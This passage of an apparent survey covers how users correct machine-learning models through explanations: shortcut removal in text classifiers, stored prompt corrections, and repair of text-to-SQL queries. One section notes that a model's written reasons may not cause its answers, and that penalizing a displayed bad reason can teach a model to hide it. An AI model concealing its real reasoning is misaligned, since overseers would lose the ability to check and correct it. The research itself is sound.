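| | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Correct profession, worst group |
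|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data without using any such data. Retraining on the biased biographies was safe here because the classifier could no longer get much information about gender. Removing features chosen by human judgement worked as well as removing features chosen using gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. Removing neurons worked less well, even when they were chosen using those labels.

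Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, and they had built the test around gender. The result shows that a person can recognize features linked to a known shortcut, but not that a user who didn't know about the shortcut would recognize them. The sparse autoencoders also left 1–15% of the variation in the representations unexplained, and a shortcut in that part has no feature to switch off.

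*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used SHIFT to compare autoencoders on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and automated the judging by having a language model decide which features were interpretable. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so the judge made little difference to how the autoencoders ranked. This is weaker evidence about correcting a real classifier, where the difficult decision is whether an understandable feature is relevant.

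*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialized to capture rarer concepts. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the original SHIFT. But a program selected the features using balanced data, so the two methods differed in both the autoencoder and the way features were selected. After retraining, the difference almost disappeared (89.5% against 89.0%). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the wider field, still describes SHIFT as a method in which a person inspects the features and removes the irrelevant ones.

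### Misleading names and missing concepts

A concept correction changes how the model treats every example it covers, so a mistake in one affects all of those examples, while a badly drawn mask affects only one. Bontempelli and colleagues note that snow may be useful for recognizing winter scenes but irrelevant for telling dogs from wolves. A user who forbids snow everywhere after seeing a few wolves would make the model worse at recognizing winter scenes. Interfaces should therefore have users specify which classes a correction applies to, and show them examples from the other classes before retraining.

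A concept's name can mislead the user too. People name a sparse feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but it may respond to something else in texts that activate it weakly. A feature labelled "female pronouns" might also respond to words about patient care, which are legitimate evidence that someone is a nurse. Showing the user both kinds of text would help them notice this before switching the feature off.

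Missing concepts are harder to handle. The CLEVR-Hans table has no column for watermarks, so a user could not write a rule against one, even if it caused the object detector to misidentify a shape. Stammer and colleagues' training loss also accepts image masks for the object detector, which would let the user mark where the watermark is. However, their experiments on the table-based model corrected only table entries.

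## Correcting text classifiers and language models

Feedback in XIL is easier to give on text than on images, because a user can object to a word such as "Posting" without outlining a region. But deep networks for text don't have one weight per word, so users can't correct them by adjusting word weights, as they did with EluciDebug. Language models can also generate explanations in sentences, which are easier to read than attributions but may reflect less accurately how the model reached its answer.

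### Design choices in the early studies

The 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed in 2021 covered a narrow range of tasks, with 13 including text classification. All 15 used English, and only two tested pretrained language models. Ten used feedback from people, four used simulated users, and one did not report who gave the feedback.

Designers first have to choose between explaining single predictions and explaining the whole model. Most of the studies did the former. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, crowd workers saw LIME explanations for ten predictions of a newsgroup classifier and picked out words that should not matter. The program deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which handled new data better after each of three rounds. Explanations of single predictions can miss a rare fault, though, and an explanation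 of the whole model may be too coarse to show it.

Designers must also decide what feedback users can give on an explanation. Most systems let users mark words as relevant or irrelevant. One hate-speech study allowed more complex corrections, such as a rule that if the word "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, the importance of both words and of their combination should increase. Such rules can express corrections that marking words cannot, but writing them takes more expertise.

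The designer also has to turn the user's reply into a change in the model. Smith-Renner and colleagues raised a word's weight by 20% for the class the user said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This worked well, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that it is unclear why 20% is the right amount. They found no study that tested which update method suits which task.

They also cite a criticism that the faults in these experiments were often too easy to fix. Simple preprocessing can remove punctuation and people's names from newsgroup posts without users' help. Other tasks have faults that users cannot correct by marking words. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and it may rely on similarities in the sentences' structure, which cannot be traced to any single word.

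### Switching off hidden features

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to judge a classifier's internal features instead of its predictions. They used small convolutional networks that scan a text in windows of two, three or four words. Each network had 30 features, each of which responded strongly to certain phrases. For each class, the final layer multiplied every feature's value by a weight and added up the results.

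For each feature, the program displayed a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with stronger activations in larger type. Ten workers each said which class the phrases suggested, or that the phrases could belong to either. If the majority disagreed with the class the network's weights favoured, the program disabled the feature by setting those weights to zero. It then retrained only the final layer on the original data.

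Suppose a post activates a feature for names such as "Keith" with a value of 2, and a feature for words such as "atheists" with a value of 1. If their weights for the atheism class are 1.5 and 0.5, they add 3 and 0.5 to that class's score. Disabling the name feature leaves 0.5. Retraining can increase the weight of the word feature but cannot restore the name feature. The name can still influence the prediction if another feature responds to it.

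Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first checked whether people could judge features from word clouds. They trained classifiers on 500 restaurant reviews and ranked the features by people's ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1, the average F1 over the classes, from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. On a second task, sorting product reviews into categories, disabling the worst-rated features lowered macro F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those contained some useful information.

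They then tested corrected classifiers on text from the same source as the training data and on text from other sources. The table gives macro F1, averaged over three networks.

| Training data | Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
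| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

On the newsgroup posts, workers' answers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The researchers had removed headers and footers, but the networks had learned to recognize atheism by names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. These names help classify other posts from the same newsgroup but not web pages, so the correction lowered the score on newsgroup posts and raised it on web pages. A developer who tested only on newsgroup posts would have concluded that the workers had made the classifier worse.

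The clothing classifier had no such obvious shortcut. One of its six disabled features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews. Disabling all six made little difference.

### When a feature mixes good and bad evidence

FIND's results on gender bias were mixed. In one test, the networks had to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses'. The researchers measured the false positive gap by adding up how far each gender's false positive rate was from the overall rate, and measured the false negative gap the same way. After the workers' corrections, the false positive gap fell from 0.250 to 0.163 and the false negative gap from 0.338 to 0.149, but macro F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

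In the other test, where the networks had to detect abusive messages, the workers' corrections increased the false positive gap from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers judged these features relevant to abuse, so the program kept them.

The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced the false positive gap to 0.205, slightly below its original level, but lowered macro F1 from 0.783 to 0.743. It also required knowing in advance that gender was the problem. More workers would not have helped, because they could only keep or discard a whole feature, and the feature combined a good reason with a bad one. SHIFT reduces this problem by switching off the finer features found by a sparse autoencoder.

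FIND also becomes laborious on larger models. BERT-base, a pretrained language model from 2018, has 768 features before its final layer, compared with 30 in these networks. The method depends on the word clouds representing the features accurately. In recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence, disabling the ten features that workers had rated in the middle hurt the restaurant-review classifier more than disabling the ten they had rated highest.

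### Clicking on words

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets users correct a pretrained language model through its word attributions. A user uploads a classifier and its training data to a web tool, which highlights the words that influenced each prediction. The user can click on a word to add or remove it as a reason for the prediction. Adding a word sets its target importance to 1, and removing it sets the target to 0. The tool then retrains the classifier with an extra loss that grows with the distance between the importance scores and these targets.

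The tool can also list words by their average importance over the whole dataset. Suppose a hate-speech classifier treats the word "muslims" as a sign of hate in every context. Removing the word from this list sets its target to 0 in every training example that contains it, so the user doesn't have to correct each example. As in FIND, a single decision affects the whole model, but here it applies to a word rather than a group of phrases.

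Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on short film reviews and simulated the corrections with words that people had marked as relevant. Accuracy on long film reviews from another collection rose from 82.0% to 94.5%. In the hate-speech test, the simulated user removed a list of words for social groups. None of the six versions of this correction improved accuracy on all three outside collections. The version that did best on posts from the social network Gab raised accuracy there from 64.5% to 67.9% but lowered it from 88.2% to 86.3% on a collection called HatEval.

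Lee and colleagues claim improvements of "up to 18%" in their abstract, but the largest gain in their published tables is 12.5 percentage points on long film reviews, or about 15% of the original accuracy. None of these gains came from people using the tool. In the only test with people, two graduate students each marked relevant words in 50 texts, taking about 60 seconds per text with the tool and 110 seconds without it. The paper does not report how accurate the marks were, so the students may have saved time partly by accepting the model's suggestions.

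### Effects on data from other sources

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), much of the same team, examined these gains more thoroughly in a separate evaluation, *ER-Test*. They trained classifiers to rely on the words that people had marked as relevant, then tested them on other collections. They combined three ways of calculating word importance with six ways of comparing it with people's marks. The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, of four of these classifiers, all trained on the short film reviews.

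| Training method | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradients, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Gradients, order only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| Learned explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

The "order only" method, like HINT, compares only the order of the importance scores. The learned explainer is a component trained to produce these scores.

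All four classifiers scored within half a point of each other on the short reviews, but the best was 21 points ahead of the worst on the long reviews. Ordinary test data would therefore be almost useless for choosing between them. None of the 18 combinations significantly improved accuracy on the short reviews, though many did so on other collections. The best choice also depended on the task. The order-only method did badly on sentiment but achieved the highest score on an unfamiliar natural language inference dataset, where it raised F1 from 46.2 to 55.3.

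Joshi and colleagues used the same kind of network as XMD and also trained it on short film reviews from the same dataset, but their classifier already reached 89.8% on the long reviews without explanations. Its accuracy varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so XMD's starting figure of 82.0% may have been unusually low, which would make its improvement look larger.

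Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people had edited film reviews to change their meaning. A review passes only if the classifier labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. This is a stricter check than accuracy, because a classifier that relies on an irrelevant phrase will often give the original and the edited versions the same label. With the gradient and absolute-difference method, the share of reviews that passed rose from 73.9% to 81.5%.

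### How many explanations are enough

Marking words in every training text is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues also tried using a general dictionary of positive and negative words. This worked about as well as individual marks on the long reviews (95.8% against 95.5%), but less well on artificial sentences designed to test specific skills, such as handling negation or spelling mistakes. A dictionary lists "delicious" as positive even when a particular sentence uses it sarcastically.

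With individual marks, marking more texts sometimes lowered accuracy. Marking a random 5% of the texts gave 92.4% accuracy on the long reviews, but marking a random 15% gave 86.2%, lower than training without explanations. Marking the 50% of texts on which the original classifier was least confident gave 76.7%, with large differences between runs. The most successful rule chose texts in which even the most important words had low importance scores, and it reached 96.5% with 5% of the texts marked. Joshi and colleagues couldn't explain why marking larger shares often gave worse results, and with three runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

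They also compared the time needed for labels and explanations, using estimates from 178 crowd workers. Labelling a text took about 141 seconds, and marking its relevant words took about 110 seconds when the worker already knew the label. Starting from 1,000 labelled texts, 30 minutes of marking words (16 texts) improved accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling new texts (615 texts).

This saving is so large partly because the new labels helped so little. Small batches slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the new workers labelled texts differently from the original ones, and the benefit became noticeable only after about 24 hours of labelling. With more time available, labelling helped more than marking words. On the contrast sets, the share of reviews that passed reached 77.1% after 48 hours of labelling, compared with 73.4% after 48 hours of marking words. The workers never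 saw the model's explanations, so the study tested how useful explanations are as training data, not whether people can spot a model's faults.

### When an explanation tells the model something new

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) considers why explanations sometimes bring no benefit. It distinguishes three ways of using explanations. A model can learn to write the explanation along with the answer, it can receive explanations as extra input, or a developer can use explanations to restrict which models the training favours. The right-reasons loss is an example of the third.

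One of their examples is the question of how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The answer "about 8 hours" does not show whether the journey is by car or by plane. Explaining that the cities are 400 km apart by road and that a car averages 50 km an hour makes it clear that the journey is by car. This helps a model that had not identified which kind of travel the question meant, but adds nothing for one that already treated it as a car journey.

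Their mathematical example makes the same point. The correct answer is either 2x or 5x, depending on a setting, so for x = 4 it is either 8 or 20. A model can learn the whole rule from labels if the input includes the setting. Without the setting, no number of labels will let the model choose correctly, and an explanation that reveals it provides information the model cannot get elsewhere.

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task with hidden information of this kind. New cases have no written explanations, so their system retrieves the most relevant explanations of earlier cases and gives them to the classifier. It reached more than 95% accuracy, compared with less than 65% for models without explanations. On three existing datasets with explanations written by people, retrieval did not improve performance. Hase and Bansal suggest that these datasets fail to meet at least one of six conditions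 for success. Large language models may also already know, or be able to infer, the information in the explanations.

A shortcut creates the same situation. If every atheism post both discusses belief and mentions Keith, a classifier could use either feature to identify these posts, and only the user's correction favours one over the other. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that explanations improved accuracy mainly on data from other sources, where the two rules can lead to different predictions.

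### Corrections that stay in memory

All the methods so far change the classifier's weights. Large language models can also use corrections placed in the prompt, the text they receive as input. A program can save a user's correction and insert it into the prompt when a similar case comes up, without retraining the model.

*Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) describes one such system, MemPrompt. For each query, the model writes a sentence about how it understood the task, followed by its answer. In one example, a user writes that John "has started using again after his mother passed", and the model writes that the question is about spending money. The user could reply that "using" means taking drugs. MemPrompt stores the reply with the query. If someone later asks about a friend who began "using" after losing a job, MemPrompt finds the earlier exchange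 and adds the stored reply to the prompt, so the model has the right meaning of the word.

The statement of understanding lets the user identify a misreading that might be hard to infer from the answer alone. It also makes the correction useful for other queries. If the user had only said that the answer was wrong, the program would have no information to give the model for the next query about someone who is "using".

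TeachMe, the system in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), stores facts in a similar way. It answers questions with a chain of reasoning that the user can inspect. Suppose it reasons that whales are fish and fish have gills, so whales breathe through gills. The user corrects the chain by stating that whales are mammals, and TeachMe adds this fact to its memory. It may retrieve the fact later when asked whether whales feed their young with milk, even though that question doesn't mention breathing.

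In one evaluation, a simulated user went through training questions and gave feedback only after wrong answers. The feedback was the central fact from a stored correct proof. The program then measured accuracy on new questions, with no further feedback. This tests whether the facts help answer new questions, but the simulated user always knew which fact was missing. A real user has to find the mistake in the chain of reasoning and know the correct fact.

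The systems in this section differ in what a correction changes:

| System | What the user sees | What the user corrects | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Word clouds | Relevance of hidden features | Final-layer weights |
| XMD | Word importance | Relevance of words | The model's weights |
| MemPrompt | The model's reading of the task | That reading | Stored feedback |
| TeachMe | A chain of reasoning | A fact | Stored facts |

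Stored corrections take effect immediately, and users can inspect or delete them, which meets EluciDebug's requirement that corrections be reversible. But the model itself still has the fault, so it can repeat a mistake if the search misses the relevant correction. The search can also return a correction where it doesn't apply. For example, a question about someone who "started using coupons again" really is about spending money, so the stored reply about drugs would mislead the model. Changing the weights avoids the search, but it takes longer and may alter unrelated answers.

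Memory is also better for supplying missing facts than for correcting shortcuts. A fact about whales is useful whenever whales come up. But to stop a classifier from associating certain names with atheism, the program would have to retrieve a warning for every post that contains one of those names, including names no user has noticed yet.

### When the stated reasons are not the cause

Correcting the reasoning a model displays works best if that reasoning produced the answer, which is hard to establish. An attribution is calculated from the model itself, although it is sometimes misleading. A written explanation is text the model has learned to produce, so it can sound sensible even when the answer depends on something it does not mention.

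Hase and Bansal cite several earlier studies that trained models to write explanations along with their answers. The models learned to write coherent explanations, but their answers were no more accurate, which Hase and Bansal call "surprising and possibly concerning". This shows that a model can get better at explaining without getting better at the task. It doesn't prove that the explanations were false, because the models might already have been using good reasons.

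A language model might label a post as atheism because it contains the name Keith, but write that the author is asking for evidence of God. The user would see a correct answer with a good reason, and so would find nothing to correct. TeachMe's simulated user would also miss this fault, because it assumes that the reasoning behind every correct answer is correct.

Now suppose the model's reasoning does mention the name, and the user deletes that sentence. If the model answers again from the edited reasoning and the answer changes, the sentence probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have other evidence for it or may still be using the name, which is still in the post. The edit affects only this post unless a program stores it or uses it for training.

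The order of the text also matters, because reasoning that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. In MemPrompt, the statement of understanding comes first, so it can influence what follows. However, the model still has the original query and may respond to parts of it that the statement leaves out. CoExplain, the rule-editing system, instead builds the network from the rules the user edited.

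Adding a missing fact to the prompt can help even when the reasoning a model displayed did not cause its answer. For example, a model that lacked the information that whales are mammals can now use it, however it reached its first answer. An edit that only removes a bad reason adds no such information, so its value depends much more on whether the displayed reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

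Training on these edits carries another risk, because penalizing a model for displaying a bad reason can teach it to hide the reason rather than abandon it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Storing corrections in memory does not create this risk unless a developer later trains the model on them. Systems that turn questions into database queries avoid part of the problem, because the query they display also computes the answer.

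## Correcting systems that turn questions into database queries

A semantic parser translates a plain-language request into a formal program. In this section, the program is usually a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Many people who use these systems can't read SQL, but software can restate a query as a few plain steps that users can check and correct. The database can then run the corrected query immediately, so the user sees the effect of the correction without retraining the parser.

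Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, give a simple example. A database has a table of locations, with columns for each location's ID, name, address and other details. A user asks for all the locations whose names contain the word "film", and the parser writes

`SELECT Address FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'`

In plain steps, the query does the following:

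1. Use the Locations table.
2. Keep the rows whose location name contains "film".
3. Return the address.

The mistake is in step 3, and the user writes, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". The repaired query is

`SELECT Location_Name FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'`

These steps describe the query, but they don't explain why the parser chose the address column. A parser that used a shortcut to write a correct query would produce the same steps as one that used the question's meaning. The user is therefore correcting the parser's output, whereas in XIL the user corrects the model's reasons.

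The steps can still reveal that a query is wrong when its answer is right. In another example from Elgohary and colleagues, the user wants the school types with exactly two schools, but the parser's query finds types with at least two. If no type has more than two, the result is correct and only the explanation shows the mistake.

### Collecting feedback on wrong queries

Elgohary and colleagues created SPLASH, a dataset of 9,314 pieces of feedback on wrong queries. A parser called Seq2Struct produced these queries from questions in Spider, a collection of about 10,000 questions on 200 databases. The researchers trained the parser on 80% of Spider's training questions, ran it on the other 20% and kept the queries that did not match the correct ones. They did this three times with different questions held back, and added some wrong queries that the parser had ranked just below its first choice.

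Ten annotators with no knowledge of SQL saw each question, the steps of the query and a sample of the database. They decided whether the steps answered the question and, if not, described the correction in about 15 words or fewer. This took six minutes on average. Other annotators then paraphrased the feedback to vary the wording.

The annotators recognized 96.4% of the correct queries that the researchers had mixed in. They also accepted 279 queries that did not match Spider's answers, and the researchers agreed with 95.5% of these decisions, because two different queries can be equivalent. This suggests that people can check a query from its steps. But the instructions told annotators that something was wrong with the steps, and most of the queries were wrong, so the results do not show how often people would notice an unexpected mistake.

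SPLASH tests whether a model can produce the correct query from the question, the database's structure, the wrong query and the feedback. The best model in the 2020 paper repaired 25.2% of the queries. Shuffling the feedback between examples cut this to 5.6%, so the model was using what people had written. The repairs raised overall accuracy, which includes the questions Seq2Struct got right at the first attempt, from 41.3% to 53.7%.

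Elgohary and colleagues compare the 25.2% with an estimated human accuracy of 81.5%. They based this estimate on reading 200 pieces of feedback, of which they judged that 81.5% described the repair completely, and did not have people repair queries. Another 13.5% described part of the repair, and 5% only rephrased the question. Incomplete feedback was most common when a query contained major errors. A person might misread complete feedback or work out the repair from partial feedback, so the estimate is better evidence about the feedback than about people's ability to repair queries.

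### Predicting edits instead of a new query

Most of Seq2Struct's mistakes were small, and over 78% of its wrong queries were within three edits of the correct one. Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, therefore trained a model to predict only the changes. For the film locations, it would need to produce two edits:

- In the SELECT clause, remove "address".
- In the SELECT clause, add "location name".

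A program applies the edits and leaves the rest of the query unchanged. A model that rewrites the whole query has to reproduce the correct parts too, and could introduce an error in the condition about "film".

NL-EDIT takes the explanation as input instead of the original SQL, because people tend to use the explanation's words in their feedback and refer to its steps by number. The researchers also trained it on 50,000 artificial examples. To make these, a program introduced up to four errors into a correct query and used templates to write feedback that would correct them.

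NL-EDIT repaired 41.2% of the SPLASH test queries. It reduced the number of errors in 72.4% of them, but increased it in 16.9%. A version trained without any feedback still repaired 19.8%, because it had learned which mistakes the parser tends to make. A version with the feedback but without the explanation repaired 26.8%.

The benefit shrank when the researchers applied NL-EDIT to stronger parsers without training it on their mistakes. The table gives percentages.

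| Parser | Correct without feedback | Correct with NL-EDIT | Share of wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3 | 61.6 | 41.1 |
| EditSQL | 57.6 | 66.6 | 28.0 |
| TaBERT | 65.2 | 71.1 | 22.7 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7 | 74.0 | 21.3 |

The last column covers only wrong queries that the system could explain to annotators. RAT-SQL produced 208 of these across 1,034 questions, so repairing 21.3% of them added 4.3 points. Even at Seq2Struct's repair rate, the gain would have been only 8.3 points, compared with 20.3 for Seq2Struct. The gain is therefore smaller mostly because RAT-SQL left fewer mistakes to repair. Those mistakes were also harder for NL-EDIT to repair, and Elgohary and colleagues suspect that NL-EDIT had trouble locating errors in the long explanations of complex queries.

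### Editing the explanation itself

With free-text feedback, a model has to work out which part of the query the user means and what should replace it. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this difficulty by letting users edit the steps. Its system, STEPS, would let the user in the film example change "Return the address" to "Return the location name".

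STEPS compares the old and new versions of the step. Fixed rules handle simple edits, such as replacing a table, column or value. For anything more complex, a trained model translates the edited step into a new SQL clause. STEPS then combines this clause with the unchanged ones and adds another table if the new clause needs it.

In a simulation with EditSQL as the parser, STEPS raised accuracy from 57.6% to 97.9%, compared with 66.6% for NL-EDIT. The simulated user had the correct query, identified every wrong step and replaced it with a paraphrased explanation of the correct clause, so the result mainly shows that STEPS can turn a correct explanation back into SQL. Tian and colleagues describe the simulation as an upper bound and also tested the system with 24 people.

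Ten participants had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. Each had ten minutes with each of three tools to complete up to eight tasks. One comparison tool came from *DIY* (short for Debug-It-Yourself) and let users replace parts of a query through drop-down menus. The other, MISP, asked yes-or-no questions about which columns belonged in the query.

| Average per person | MISP | DIY | STEPS |
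|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Share of completed tasks correct | 57% | 68% | 86% |

People with and without SQL experience did about equally well, which is good evidence that the explanations made the queries accessible. Participants felt most confident with STEPS, although about one in seven of the queries they completed was still wrong. Every condition included a repair tool, so it is unclear how many queries were correct before anyone edited them. Participants couldn't edit the SQL directly, which the four fluent users might have preferred.

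Some corrections require adding a step. *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021) describes a system that lets users replace, insert or delete whole sub-questions. With a deliberately imperfect parser, about 37% of the sub-questions needed replacing, 23% inserting and only about 1% deleting. A missing step is probably harder to notice than a wrong one, because it doesn't appear on the screen.

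### How simulated feedback differs from real feedback

Collecting new feedback for every parser is slow, at six minutes per annotation. Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, trained a language model on SPLASH to write the feedback instead. A program first compares the wrong query with the correct one and describes the change with a template, such as "find location name in place of address". The language model then rewrites the description to sound more like a user's own words.

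Yan and colleagues simulated feedback on about 2,400 of EditSQL's mistakes and added it to the training data for a repair model. When tested on feedback written by people, the model then repaired 29.2% of EditSQL's wrong queries, up from 25.7%. Adding the unmodified templates instead did not improve this rate and made partial repairs worse, perhaps because the templates do not resemble the way people write. In another experiment, feedback from a simulator trained on only 5% of SPLASH brought the repair model close to the performance of one trained on the full dataset. Each experiment used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

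It is hard to measure whether simulated feedback describes the right correction. The researchers trained a program to score this, but its scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.19. Two standard measures of text similarity did worse, at 0.03 and 0.08.

The simulator also did not learn from the feedback on some of the hardest mistakes. Yan and colleagues removed 805 SPLASH examples in which the repair required adding or removing a whole subquery (a query inside another query), because people's feedback on them was often inaccurate. In one example, the user wants the studios that have not produced films directed by Walter Hill. The wrong query finds every studio with a film by any other director, so its results can include studios that have worked with both Hill and someone else. The explanation describes this as finding studios "for which director not equals Walter Hill", which sounds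 very similar to the question. The annotator wrote only "don't repeat", which does not identify the fault.

This shows that a plain-language explanation can describe a query accurately and still be ambiguous to the person checking it. The mistake would be easier to see if that person saw a studio that the query wrongly includes, along with that studio's films.

### Where repair tools did not help

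*An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing tools helped people repair mistakes made by three strong parsers of the time. In the study, 26 people worked through wrong queries for 45 minutes and completed an average of 22 each. For each query, a program randomly offered direct SQL editing alone or one of three tools: DIY, MISP or SQLVis, which shows the query as a diagram. The table gives the results from an extended version of the paper, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024).

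| Method | Correct repairs | Seconds per correct repair | Seconds for easy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 | 32 |
| DIY | 56% | 111 | 56 |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 | 79 |
| MISP | 53% | 129 | 96 |

The differences in accuracy and overall time were not statistically significant. The difference in time was significant on easy queries, where direct editing was fastest. On hard queries, people repaired only 30% correctly on average, and the tools did not significantly improve accuracy.

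Most participants found DIY useful for identifying mistakes, but half did not find it useful for repairing them. They could use its menus to replace a column or table but not to add, remove or reorganize clauses, and it gave them little help checking their repairs. MISP sometimes introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in the SELECT clause, it also changed a column in the part of the query that joined two tables. STEPS, which some of the same researchers developed, limits this problem by regenerating only the clause the user edited.

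The comparison may favour direct editing, because Ning and colleagues counted a query as directly edited when participants ignored a tool. People may have been more likely to ignore a tool when the mistake was easy to fix. Experienced users ignored DIY on 47% of the queries for which it was available, compared with 14% for novices. All the queries were wrong, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a mistake during ordinary use.

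DIY and MISP gave poor results in both this study and the STEPS study. Neither study compared STEPS with direct editing, so STEPS's advantage over those two tools doesn't show that it would help someone who already knows SQL.

### Clarifying questions with current language models

These user studies used parsers that are now old, but language models also make mistakes that people could repair easily. In the 2024 paper, Ning and colleagues tested a GPT-4-based parser and found that 304 of its 2,288 queries were wrong. About 19% of the wrong queries needed only a one-word change.

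Newer benchmarks also test whether a model can find out what the user wants. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) contains 900 tasks that involve ambiguous requests and require the model to keep track of earlier parts of the conversation. It has a conversational mode and an autonomous mode in which the model plans its own actions. The researchers found a large gap between how well models write SQL and how well they interact. Models released since October 2025 may have narrowed this gap.

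A model can prevent some errors by asking the user questions before showing a query. If a request for "film locations" could mean names or addresses, the model could ask which the user wants. But it may not detect the ambiguity, so the user still needs to check the query. *BIRD-INTERACT* uses a simulated user, so it does not measure how well people would check queries.

### Repairing one query or improving the parser

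NL-EDIT, STEPS, DIY and MISP repair individual queries but leave the parser unchanged. If another user asks for the film locations, the parser may again return their addresses instead. A program could store the correction and reuse it for similar questions, as MemPrompt does, or use the repaired query as a new training example. But if people made as many mistakes as they did with STEPS, about one in seven of those examples would be wrong.

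Some systems use feedback to improve the parser. Elgohary and colleagues describe one from 2017 in which people judged whether a query had produced the right result. Queries that people approved became training examples, and crowd workers supplied correct versions of the others. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) trains two parsers together. One interprets questions, and the other interprets feedback on the first parser's mistakes so that the first can learn from users' explanations.

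In *Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser*, Nakos and Forbus (2024) work with a parser that uses hand-written knowledge. They aim to ask the user a series of questions to locate the faulty piece of knowledge, so that the system can correct it directly. So far, they have demonstrated only the diagnosis, on synthetic examples.

None of these approaches asks users which words in a question should have influenced the query, as XIL would. Ning and colleagues found some evidence that this could help. For 200 questions, they compared the words that two SQL experts considered important with those that most influenced a parser. The two sets of words overlapped significantly more when the parser's query was correct. This is only a correlation, and they did not test whether training the parser to rely on the experts' words would reduce its mistakes.

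## How well corrections remove shortcuts

Shortcuts are easiest to study when researchers plant them. The researchers know which pixels the shortcut occupies, so a program can supply perfect masks. They can also randomize the shortcut in the test pictures to see how much a model still relies on it. Natural shortcuts are harder to study because the test data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, and there may be others that nobody has noticed.

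### Six methods on planted shortcuts

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same small network with six correction methods on the decoy digits and decoy clothing pictures. Five of the methods change the loss, and the sixth adds counterexamples, as CAIPI does. Every training picture had a stored mask. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, and training time for the clothing pictures.

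| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 95 |
| Right-reasons loss | 98.8 | 89.4 | 489 |
| Grad-CAM version | 97.4 | 78.6 | 284 |
| Right for Better Reasons | 99.1 | 87.6 | 1,205 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 445 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 341 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 179 |

All six methods worked on the digits, with accuracies within 2.5 points of each other. On the clothing pictures, the best method scored 31 points higher than the worst. Three methods restored almost all the lost accuracy, the Grad-CAM version and CDEP restored 18 to 20 of the 31 points, and HINT restored none. Right for Better Reasons scored highest on the digits, but on the clothing pictures it did slightly worse than the right-reasons loss and took two and a half times as long. The digit scores look reliable,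 since Rieger and colleagues had earlier measured 97.2% for CDEP and 99.0% for a penalty on input gradients.

These are best-case results because Friedrich and colleagues chose each method's λ by its accuracy on test pictures in which the squares no longer indicated the class. A user who has only the original data has no such pictures. The right-reasons loss was least sensitive to λ, while Right for Better Reasons, HINT and CDEP sometimes fell to chance accuracy during training.

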